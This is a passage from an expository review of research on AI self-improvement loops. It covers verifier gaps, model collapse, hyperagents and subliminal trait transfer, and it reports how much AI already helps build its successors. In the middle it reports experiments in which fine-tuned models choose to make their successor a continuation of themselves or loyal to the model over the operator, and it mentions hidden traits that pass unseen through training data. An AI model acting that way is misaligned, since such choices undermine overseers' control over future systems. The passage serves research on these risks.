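The solver's uncertainty levels off along the same kind of curve. Its total improvement is

α / (α − β) × (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*).

Suppose the solver starts 20 units behind the verifier, improves three times as fast, and eventually catches up. By then, the solver has improved by 30 units and the verifier by 10. Each round's gain is e^(−*k*(α − β)) times the previous one. This ratio is constant and is below 1 because α is larger than β, so the plateau follows from the model's assumptions. If the verifier improved as fast as the solver, the gap would never close and the ratio would be 1.

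The equations also suggest that a better judging prompt can raise the solver's ceiling. If a prompt makes the verifier 5 units better at the start, the solver in this example eventually gains 37.5 units instead of 30. The gain ratio stays the same unless the prompt also makes the verifier improve faster during training.

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on small Phi and Llama models, mainly on math problems. Over ten rounds, exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty closely, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on competition math and from 73% to 89% on school math, but these figures are for problems used in training. The close fit is only modest support for the theory, since many smooth curves that level off would fit ten points well. A better test would fit the curve to the first few rounds and check how well it predicts the rest.

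The measure has a weakness, because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. This happened in the longer reinforcement learning runs that ended in collapse, but not here.

How much a model gained depended on its earlier training. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a Llama model with a billion weights. In the least trained version, the gap closed at a rate of 0.244 per round, or a gain ratio of about 0.78. Its solver rate α was 146, compared with 16 for the version already trained with reinforcement learning. Developers who start from a heavily trained model should therefore expect smaller gains than experiments on less trained models suggest.

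Answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised final accuracy on competition math by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. On school math, where DeepSeek was only slightly more accurate than the self-trained models, its answers made little difference to Phi and slightly hurt Llama. Whether the answers were added early, late or evenly changed the results by at most 2.2 points. Outside information apparently helps only when it is better than what the model can already produce.

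### Gains over several rounds

Gains also shrink when the judge is reliable. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended self-training on medical questions to five rounds with a small Qwen model. STaR, which trains on reasoning that leads to correct answers, and a similar method called ReST-EM both improved the model at first and then made it worse. The paper's own method, which collects more of the difficult examples, kept improving the model, but by less each round.

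*ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite proofs so that they are shorter or better organized. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds of training, after which scores levelled off or fell. This is probably because the model learned the most common and useful rewriting patterns first, leaving less to learn from its later outputs. Better self-judgment alone would not solve this, because the model can select only from the rewrites it produces.

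### Following an update through the next one

An update can raise a model's score and still leave it in a poor state for further training. Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026), in *Third Eye*, tested for this by following every candidate successor through another update:

1. The original model attempts math or programming problems and tries up to eight times to correct each one it got wrong. A program keeps only the corrections that match the answer key or pass the tests.
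2. The researchers train three candidates, each on a different pair of corrections.
3. Each candidate then corrects its own mistakes and trains on two of the results. The researchers repeat this step three times from each candidate.
4. They test every model on the kind of problem it trained on, on less familiar problems in the same field, and on general knowledge. The score is the average change from the original model.

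They did 64 runs with five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, producing 192 candidates and 576 second updates. They chose the best candidate in each run using questions separate from those used for the final score, so that a lucky result in the selection could not inflate that score. The table shows the average change from the original model, in percentage points.

| Model | Average candidate, one update | Best candidate, one update | Average candidate, two updates | Best candidate, two updates |
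|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 | +0.28 | −3.71 | −3.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.20 | −3.42 | −7.56 | −5.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.75 | −0.44 | −1.55 | −1.12 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.65 | −3.41 | −8.02 | −7.67 |

Llama 3.2 was the only model whose best candidate improved, and that gain was too small to distinguish from no change. Nine of its runs had a positive score after one update, but seven of those nine were negative after two, so the first step can be misleading. Without a reliable first gain to divide by, we can't calculate a useful gain ratio.

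With all five models, the best immediate choice was still slightly better than the average candidate after the second update, though these averages don't show how often another candidate overtook it. More importantly, it scored lower on average than the untouched original after two updates with every model, so the best decision would have been not to train. Comparing only the candidates would not have shown this.

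Every correction had passed an outside check, so bad judgments can't explain the losses. The models weren't mainly forgetting unrelated knowledge either. After the second update, Llama 3.2 lost a further 6.5 points on the kind of problem it had trained on and almost nothing on general knowledge. Some of the loss came from formatting. The scoring program couldn't extract a number from 10.2% of its school math answers, up from 4.5%.

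The experiment differs greatly from ordinary training because each update used only two corrections and showed the model each of them 200 times. Dutta and colleagues tried fewer training steps and larger sets of corrections, but the results were too uncertain to show whether either helped. They also couldn't establish that the second loss depended on the first update, so this training procedure may do a little damage each time, regardless of earlier updates.

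### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The experiments so far use an improvement procedure that people designed and kept fixed. A system that could also improve the procedure might avoid the shrinking gains. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the software around a language model, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to develop further. The earlier system uses a fixed procedure, written by people, to choose what to change.

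A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues call this "metacognitive self-modification". They use "metacognitive" to mean that the system can change its own improvement procedure. The system can do this without judging whether its answers are right.

Some of the evolved programs acquired a form of monitoring and control. One recorded scores across versions and noted that a recent change had made its paper reviews far too favourable, then used the note to plan the next edit. But it relied on scores from outside tests.

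The researchers ran each method five times for 100 iterations on two tasks together. The tasks were to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on new tests, where higher is better.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
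| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The starting program scored zero on paper review because its answers were not in the required format. Since a coin flip would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right, much of the rise to 0.71 could come from learning the format. The versions with a median of zero may have failed mainly because of formatting. Hyperagents did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the hand-adapted system on either task, and that system is a more demanding comparison. On programming, hyperagents rose from 0.08 to 0.27, about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine had gained.

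The strongest evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better comes from moving it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. The researchers froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. Meta agents from the earlier runs raised the score by 0.63, while the original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0. Moving only the evolved meta agent raised the score by 0.62, and moving only the task agent raised it by 0.10. This is a fair comparison of the original and evolved meta agents, although the starting score was again zero because of formatting.

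The evidence for compounding is weaker. When the whole program could keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 on math grading and new ones reached 0.61. This difference was not statistically significant, so the earlier self-improvement may have sped up early progress without improving the final result. Hyperagents that started from a working grader raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, which is probably a better guide to the gains available once a system has solved its formatting problems.

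An experimenter could estimate how the ability to improve changes over time by saving the meta agent at several points in a run and giving each version the same new task. If each version beat the last by a growing margin, that would be evidence of acceleration. Zhang and colleagues did not find this, and state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Each successor was a new program built around the same language model, whose weights never changed. The tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on also stayed fixed.

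*CoEvoBench* (2026) lets a language model act as a researcher that can revise a system's software and retrain its model. In most runs, the first candidate accounted for most of the gain. New records also became rarer in runs that produced five or more candidates. Of the later iterations, those in the second half beat the previous record less than half as often as those in the first half. In one long run, the only two late gains came when the researcher first revised the software and then retrained the model to use it. This suggests changing several parts together can sometimes get past a plateau.

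Without outside tests, a system can keep revising itself without improving. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote its own instructions about 100 times. Around 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, yet the rewrites produced no measurable change in behaviour. The model's own judgment was no guide to its progress. At one point it described a revision as a "significant improvement" in empathy and ethics, though it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels.

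### Loss of variety

A successor can also lose abilities that its average score doesn't measure. Suppose one proof in 100 uses an unusual method, and each generation trains on 100 proofs written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. In that case, a model that learns only from those proofs won't learn the method, and neither will its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this kind of decline. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which the output no longer reflects the variety of the original data. Unlike reward hacking, model collapse doesn't depend on a reward, because repeated sampling is enough to lose information.

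Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse did not occur when each generation kept the original data and added new model output to it. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates the next batch from its estimate. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds as much random error as the first, so after ten generations the variance of the estimate is ten times its original size.

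If the batches accumulate instead, generation *n* averages over *n* batches, so the new random error shrinks to 1/*n* of its former size and adds only 1/*n*² to the variance. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this number and extends the result to other statistical models. *Position* (2025) points out that real data becomes an ever smaller share of an accumulating dataset, so avoiding this kind of collapse doesn't require a constant share of real data.

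*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes negligible, and that larger models can degrade more when the synthetic data is poor. It disagrees with Gerstgrasser and colleagues partly because they use "collapse" differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with an equal amount of purely real data, and shows that synthetic data can be a bad substitute. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. A developer who retains the original data can keep the errors bounded and still gain less from synthetic data than from more real data.

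Much of this theory concerns simple statistical models that learn from unselected samples, whereas developers usually filter a language model's output before training on it. Filtering can remove errors, but it can also remove unusual correct answers, as Song and colleagues suspect happened in their self-training experiment. Keeping the original data guards against losing what people have already written, but it doesn't ensure that the loop produces anything better.

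### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on traits through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats", then have it write something unrelated, usually sequences of numbers.
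2. Remove any output that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction.
4. Ask this student about its preferences, for instance its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student sometimes names the teacher's favourite much more often than before. Filtering for correct or harmless content may therefore miss part of what a successor learns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for one trait can miss a change.

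Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5 7B. Only the first teacher trained on text about owls, and every later model was a fresh copy of the original trained on number sequences from the model before it. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls every time, while the original model never did in 300 replies. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then declined slowly to 21.1% in the tenth, with each generation keeping about 90% of the previous rate on average.

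Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their activations still showed a shift toward the trait. Adding that shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A successor can therefore carry a trait that an ordinary test of its behaviour doesn't reveal.

These results come from favourable conditions. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. In another line, the teacher answered the number task mostly in words, so few examples reached the student and the trait disappeared. In the original number experiments, the student and teacher also had to share a base model or behave very similarly. Self-training usually meets that condition, but a laboratory training a new model from scratch may not.

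The type of training matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Vo and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights. Traits can also transfer through ordinary text, not just numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text with GPT-4.1 nano and found strong transfer for two of five traits, weak transfer for two and none for one.

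Most of these tests use harmless preferences, such as liking owls, because they are easy to measure. A teacher's overconfidence might pass to its students in the same way, but tests of preferences are weak evidence about habits of judgment. An experimenter could test this by training some students on number sequences from an overconfident teacher and others on sequences from a well-calibrated one, then comparing the students' calibration.

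### Successors as continuations

A model that prepares training data could also choose what its successor becomes. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether such choices depend on what a model takes "I" to mean. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five meanings: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho filtered out any statement of a wish, intention or value.

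They then described a scenario where the model had developed a more capable successor and would soon retire. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, as an individual that put the model's instructions above the operator's, or as one that followed the operator. The table shows how often the five models chose each option, on average.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Its continuation | Follows the model | Follows the operator |
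|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor has different weights and runs as a different process, but it can belong to the same family or share a goal or preferences. The choice of continuation rose most in those three cases. A general increase in self-protective answers doesn't easily explain this pattern.

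In a second situation, the model could leave six sets of identity training data in equal shares or raise one set to half of the total. The models raised the set that matched their own self-conception 67% to 88% of the time, depending on which self-conception they had learned. A simpler possible explanation is that they favoured statements they had just learned to treat as true. Models trained to identify with the running process raised their own set 69% of the time, even though no successor could be them by their own definition. The original models kept the shares equal only a third of the time.

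Hao and Ho used a third situation to separate these explanations. The model could give its successor the same goal, family or preferences as its own, or different ones, and could also train the successor to identify with them. Models that defined themselves by their goal, family or preferences passed on their own in 94% to 98% of responses. They rarely chose a successor that defined itself the same way but had a different goal or different preferences. However, the untrained models also passed on their own preferences 98% of the time, so the added training can't be the source of that choice.

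These are all answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary successors. No model trained another or could have, and the researchers used LoRA with a single random seed, so the result doesn't show that a model helping with real development would act this way. Developers can still use the result when a model selects training data, by checking whether it favours material resembling itself over equally good material from elsewhere.

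## Arguments about what limits the loop

Experiments over a few generations can show that gains shrank in a particular setup, but not that gains must always shrink. Some researchers have tried to settle that question by argument instead. They assume different things about what a loop can draw on from outside, so whether their conclusions apply to real systems depends largely on whether those systems meet the assumptions.

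### Who decides what to learn

In *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the missing part is metacognition of the agent's own. They apply the word to learning: knowing what one can do, planning what to practise and how, and checking whether the practice works. Their argument has three premises:

1. Sustained improvement depends on good decisions about what to learn, how to learn it and whether the learning is working.
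2. In most current systems, people make these decisions in advance and build them into a fixed procedure.
3. A fixed procedure eventually stops working, because the tasks change or because the agent outgrows it.

They conclude that an agent has to make and revise these decisions itself if it is to keep improving across many kinds of task.

STaR is their example of a fixed procedure. Its designers decided in advance to show the model the answer as a hint when it failed, and the method is hard to use on tasks without known answers. Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, makes more of the decisions itself. It stores each new skill as a short program, keeps track of what it can do, and uses that record to pick its next task. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, although its method of learning each skill never changed.

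Voyager is good evidence that an agent can usefully choose its own tasks. It is much weaker evidence that self-judgment can replace outside feedback, because the agent can easily measure its progress by the items it crafts in the game.

For the third premise, Liu and van der Schaar cite Song and colleagues' finding that fixed self-training loops lose their effect as the generation-verification gap closes. But this finding also counts against the conclusion Liu and van der Schaar draw, because an agent that controlled its own training would still rely on the same failing judgments unless it also found better feedback. Hyperagents rewrote their own improvement procedure with some success, but they used outside tests to score each version.

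The argument therefore makes a good case that fixed procedures are a bottleneck, but a weaker case that self-management would remove it. Liu and van der Schaar favour dividing the decisions between people and agents, and warn that an agent directing its own learning could acquire unsafe behaviour or learn to exploit its reward.

Models may not lack these skills for long. Cao and colleagues found that models often have useful information about their chances of success and don't act on it, so developers could gain a lot by training them to use it. Such training could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A model that caught more of its own errors would be less likely to mislead alignment researchers with convincing but wrong arguments. The same skill would make the model better at building more capable systems, so the safety benefit would probably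 come with faster AI progress in general.

### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and sometimes evolve into more complex forms. He proposed a critical level of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines that are equally or more complex. He never defined this level exactly, but he linked it to the ability to self-reproduce.

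Self-reproduction seems to require a machine that contains a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design avoids this by using one plan in two ways:

1. A copier duplicates the plan without interpreting it.
2. A constructor follows one copy of the plan and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

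The plan describes the machinery but not itself, because the copier copies the plan. If the plan also describes an extra part with some other function, the machine's descendants inherit accidental changes to that description, and more capable machines can evolve.

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem provides something similar for software. Take any rule that turns one program into another, as long as a computer can apply it to every program and always finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like its altered version *f*(*e*):

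φ_e ≃ φ_f(e).

A programmer can therefore write a program that uses its own complete source code without reading it from a file. The simplest example, called a quine, prints its own code.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a threshold like von Neumann's for self-improving AI. By "introspection" they mean a program's ability to simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, which is much more demanding than noticing an injected concept. Their self-improving program reads its code, simulates it, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version, which then does the same. The steps of their argument have very different kinds of support:

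| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A program can obtain its own code and simulate it for a limited time | Kleene's theorem |
| A self-contained system that can make any chosen edit to itself must hold a description of its whole body | Theorem, under two assumptions |
| No program can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement | Theorem |
| Only a system with this self-describing structure can keep modifying itself recursively | Conjecture |
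| Plateaus and model collapse in AI resemble machines below von Neumann's threshold | Analogy |
| Nothing shows that current language models have crossed the threshold | Review of experiments and model design |

The second row depends on two assumptions, that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system computes its own edits. The first generally doesn't hold for real systems, because laboratories keep a model's weights and code in files that a program with permission can read and edit, as hyperagents do with their own code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system doesn't need an internal self-description but say it still depends on outside support. It does, but depending on stored files doesn't obviously limit how much a system can improve.

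Useful improvement also requires far less than the ability to make any chosen edit. A model could design a successor from scratch without a description of itself, just as people design language models without a full description of their own brains.

Another of their theorems states that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a series of self-edits. The proof substitutes a rule that tries every possible text in order and an evaluator that accepts them all, so it shows only that suitable rules could lead to any program, including worse ones. A given program has only one path, because each edit follows from the rules stored in it, and if those rules leave it unchanged, it will stay the same forever.

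The equation for the self-improving program has a similar problem. Read literally, it describes a program that behaves the same before and after it modifies itself, which would be no improvement. The program that Zhang and colleagues describe in words does exist, because Kleene's theorem also applies to a slightly different rule, which turns each program into one that prints a modified version of the original's code. But the theorem guarantees only that such a program exists, not that its modifications help.

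Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this limit. They write that crossing the threshold would not guarantee rising performance, and that their placement of current models below it is a judgment about the models' design that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They base this judgment on the lack of established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, the fact that the weights are far too large to fit in a prompt, and the limited amount of computation a model does for each fragment of text. A model can partly get around the limit on computation by writing out its reasoning.

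### Proof instead of self-judgment

The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces fallible self-judgment with proof. It works on its task while searching for a proof that a particular rewrite of its own code would be worthwhile. It can rewrite almost any part of its software, including the proof search, but only after proving that

expected reward from switching now > expected reward from continuing to search.

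A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so any switch the machine makes is the best choice according to its axioms. Zhang and colleagues argue that their program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if it accepts only changes with such a proof.

The Gödel machine's guarantee covers only the changes that the machine makes, and the machine may never find a proof that a useful change is worth making. The axioms also have to describe the machine's environment, so a mistake in them can lead it to prove that a harmful change is worthwhile. The reward comes from outside the machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name but relies on tests instead of proofs.

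A system that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its evaluator and any safety rules in that code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any rule that must always hold has to be enforced by something the system can't edit, such as separate hardware or human oversight.

### Whether a closed loop can add information

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) mainly argues that training on text doesn't by itself produce an ideal predictor, which would consider every program that could have generated the data and favour short ones. It also argues, from two premises, that a model can't improve merely by training on its own output.

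The first concerns imitation. If *Q* is the distribution of text the predecessor writes and *R* is the successor's distribution, the successor's average training loss is

*H*(*Q*) + D_KL(*Q* ‖ *R*).

*H*(*Q*) depends only on the predecessor, and the second term is zero only when *R* = *Q*, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. A successor trained on limited samples will differ from the predecessor by chance, but nothing pushes those differences toward better answers.

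The second premise is the data-processing inequality. If a system computes an output *Y* from data *D*, then *Y* can't contain more information about some outside fact *M* than *D* did:

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*).

Zenil and colleagues conclude that recursively training a model on its own output does not in itself improve the model. For example, a model can't discover last night's lottery numbers by generating more text.

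Both premises are sound, but they still allow considerable room for improvement. The first applies to a successor that imitates everything its predecessor writes, whereas self-training usually selects which answers to imitate. Song and colleagues' measurements show that selecting by the model's own judgments can make those answers a better target, at least for a few rounds. Zenil and colleagues accept that selection changes the process but warn that a model that both proposes and judges its answers may only become more consistent with itself.

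The second premise limits how much information the data contain, but a system can still find more of that information by doing more computation. Suppose one of eight boxes contains a coin. The contents of all the boxes give 3 bits of information about where the coin is, enough to identify one box in eight. A program with time to open only four boxes gains 2 bits on average, and one that opens seven gains all 3. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about factoring a large number, where the answer is fixed but takes computation to find.

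They also accept that a loop can improve with little or no human data if something independent determines what counts as success. A chess program, for example, can generate all its own training games because the rules determine who won.

As in the earlier work on accumulating data, Zenil and colleagues find that the share of outside data can keep falling, but they add that it must not fall too fast. In their simple model, if outside data make up 1/2 of the first update, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 updates. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error never goes away. The model describes only how a system drifts from the outside data, not how it could become better than those data.

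Zenil and colleagues illustrated the difference between closed and open loops with a search program instead of a language model. The program had to identify 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of 0s and 1s. It started with the first eight digits of each sequence and added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Later digits predicted | Rules identified | Average rounds needed |
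|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| The true digit where its leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count an unidentified rule as 15 rounds. The closed loop had almost no chance of succeeding because each new digit only repeated what the program already believed, so the comparison illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Still, all three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency could not be used to tell which was improving. The program learned fastest when it used its own uncertainty to choose what to check, which is a form of monitoring and control.

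In another test, the program had only the first 16 digits but could search through longer and longer rules. It averaged over all the rules that fitted those digits and correctly predicted 74.8% of the next 64, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16. The search had a large advantage because the true rule was always among those it considered. Even so, extra computation improved predictions without new data.

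The paper also offers weak evidence about judges that share a model's faults. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 open language models on simple digit sequences and examined the part of their predictions that no combination of simple rules could explain. The correlation in this part was 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. Zenil and colleagues describe this result as exploratory, but it suggests that a judge from a different family may be somewhat more independent.

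Their remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit rules, equations or programs and testing what follows from them. A neural network that did this would meet their requirement, and they describe the recent models Fable and Astra as already partly doing so. Their argument therefore allows far more progress than is suggested by the paper's subtitle, which states that self-improvement and a singularity are not near without such methods.

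### Counting outside resources

Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, asks which yes-or-no problems a self-revising agent could ever solve, given unlimited time and memory. Let *A* stand for everything the agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher. Lu calls the set of problems that some program can solve with the help of *A* a layer, written *C*(*A*). The argument runs as follows:

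1. Each revision the agent makes is itself a computation that uses *A*.
2. A single program with access to *A* can carry out the whole sequence of revisions.
3. Any problem the agent can solve for every input is therefore already in *C*(*A*).

This remains true even if the agent rewrites the part of itself that makes the improvements. In particular, the agent can never decide, for every program that uses *A*, whether that program will eventually stop.

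An agent *A* that gains a new resource *E* can use both together, written *A* ⊕ *E*, which may or may not enlarge its layer. Consulting a language model that runs for a limited time does not enlarge the layer, however useful the model is, because an ordinary computer can calculate its answers. Lu points out that staying within a layer does not limit practical improvement. An agent could store more and more answers and so respond quickly to an ever larger range of questions. An early chatbot and a current model are also in the same layer, so we can infer little from this limit about how far AI can progress.

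Lu's results on learning from a teacher matter more in practice. Suppose an agent has to identify one of 4,096 possible rules from yes-or-no answers. Each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so in the worst case the agent needs at least 12 answers, however it rewrites itself between questions. For the rules Lu studies, 12 well-chosen questions are also enough, after which the agent can work without the teacher. But the agent can tell when it has asked enough only if it knows in advance how the possible rules are structured.

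In a small experiment on such rules, Lu compared a simple fixed method of choosing questions with an agent that revised its own method. After the mix of questions changed, the fixed method could answer 53.2% of them with certainty, compared with 49.7% for the agent, and took about a ninth of the time. Before the change, the agent had accepted revisions that raised its measured score without increasing the share of questions it could answer.

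Lu also rejects the claim that undecidable problems prove that people will always be needed. Human input is necessary only if a person is the only source of some information the task requires.

### Limits on a loop with outside feedback

Only a closed loop is limited by a lack of new information about the world or by the lack of direction in pure self-imitation. An experiment, a user's complaint or an expert's correction can overcome both limits, but only for the questions it bears on. For example, a programming model that learns from test results may get no better at judging historical claims. The need for a complete internal self-description applies only to a system that nobody supplies with its own code.

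An open loop still needs enough outside answers. If a successor's design depends on facts that only an experiment can reveal, the model still has to wait for the result, however fast it thinks. Better self-judgment can reduce the number of experiments, as it did for the search program that checked the digits it was least sure of, but not below the minimum the problem requires.

Another limit is that both people and machines still lack a general test for improvement. Developers can test a successor on many tasks, but testing alone can't show that it is better in every situation, and human reviewers may approve errors that look convincing.

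None of these arguments gives a value for the gain ratio. In mathematics, for instance, theorems follow from the axioms, so a system with a proof checker could keep making discoveries for a very long time without new information about the world. But how quickly it made them would depend on how hard the remaining proofs were to find and how much each discovery helped with the next.

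## How far AI systems already help build their successors

Laboratories' models learn from test results, experiments and people's decisions rather than in closed loops, so we can't use arguments about closed loops to work out how much AI already contributes to new models. We need figures from inside the companies, and most of the public ones come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases, using a scheme from the research organization Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI counted how much text its coding agents produced for each kind of work. (An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, for example to edit files and run programs.) In January 2026 most of the text was research and infrastructure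 code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. These counts show which jobs researchers hand over most, but they understate planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence.

### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. The current figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the untraced lines were generated automatically. The count doesn't depend on any model's judgment, but it measures only who wrote the code, and people may still have decided what the code should do.

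The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Faster coding also speeds up only part of a project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 56%, of its former time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic already faces it, since its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

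Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a larger effect. He calculates that an eightfold increase in code means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

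Anthropic also uses Claude to measure how well Claude codes. A Claude judge reads each coding session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. The judge can see some outside evidence, such as an engineer stepping in, but if neither the engineer nor the judge notices a mistake, the session counts as a success. The rate could also rise if engineers trust Claude more and check its work less.

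Before engineers merge a change, another Claude reviews it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This is a better test because the faulty changes were already known from the incidents. But Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer would have raised false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. Engineers also wrote the faulty code in this test. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in its own code, since the writer and the reviewer could share blind spots.

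### Experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

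Anthropic warns that these figures do not measure speed-ups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. They are still useful for comparing models, since all the models start from the same code. The test requires little self-judgment, because the model can run the program to see whether a change helped.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements, so the claim still needs an outside check.

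By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organization worked. This includes time spent on failed work. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but growth in OpenAI's computing power could account for part of the increase.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether the agents succeeded at researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful cases. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 60 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 75%, although the real rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

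### Automated alignment research

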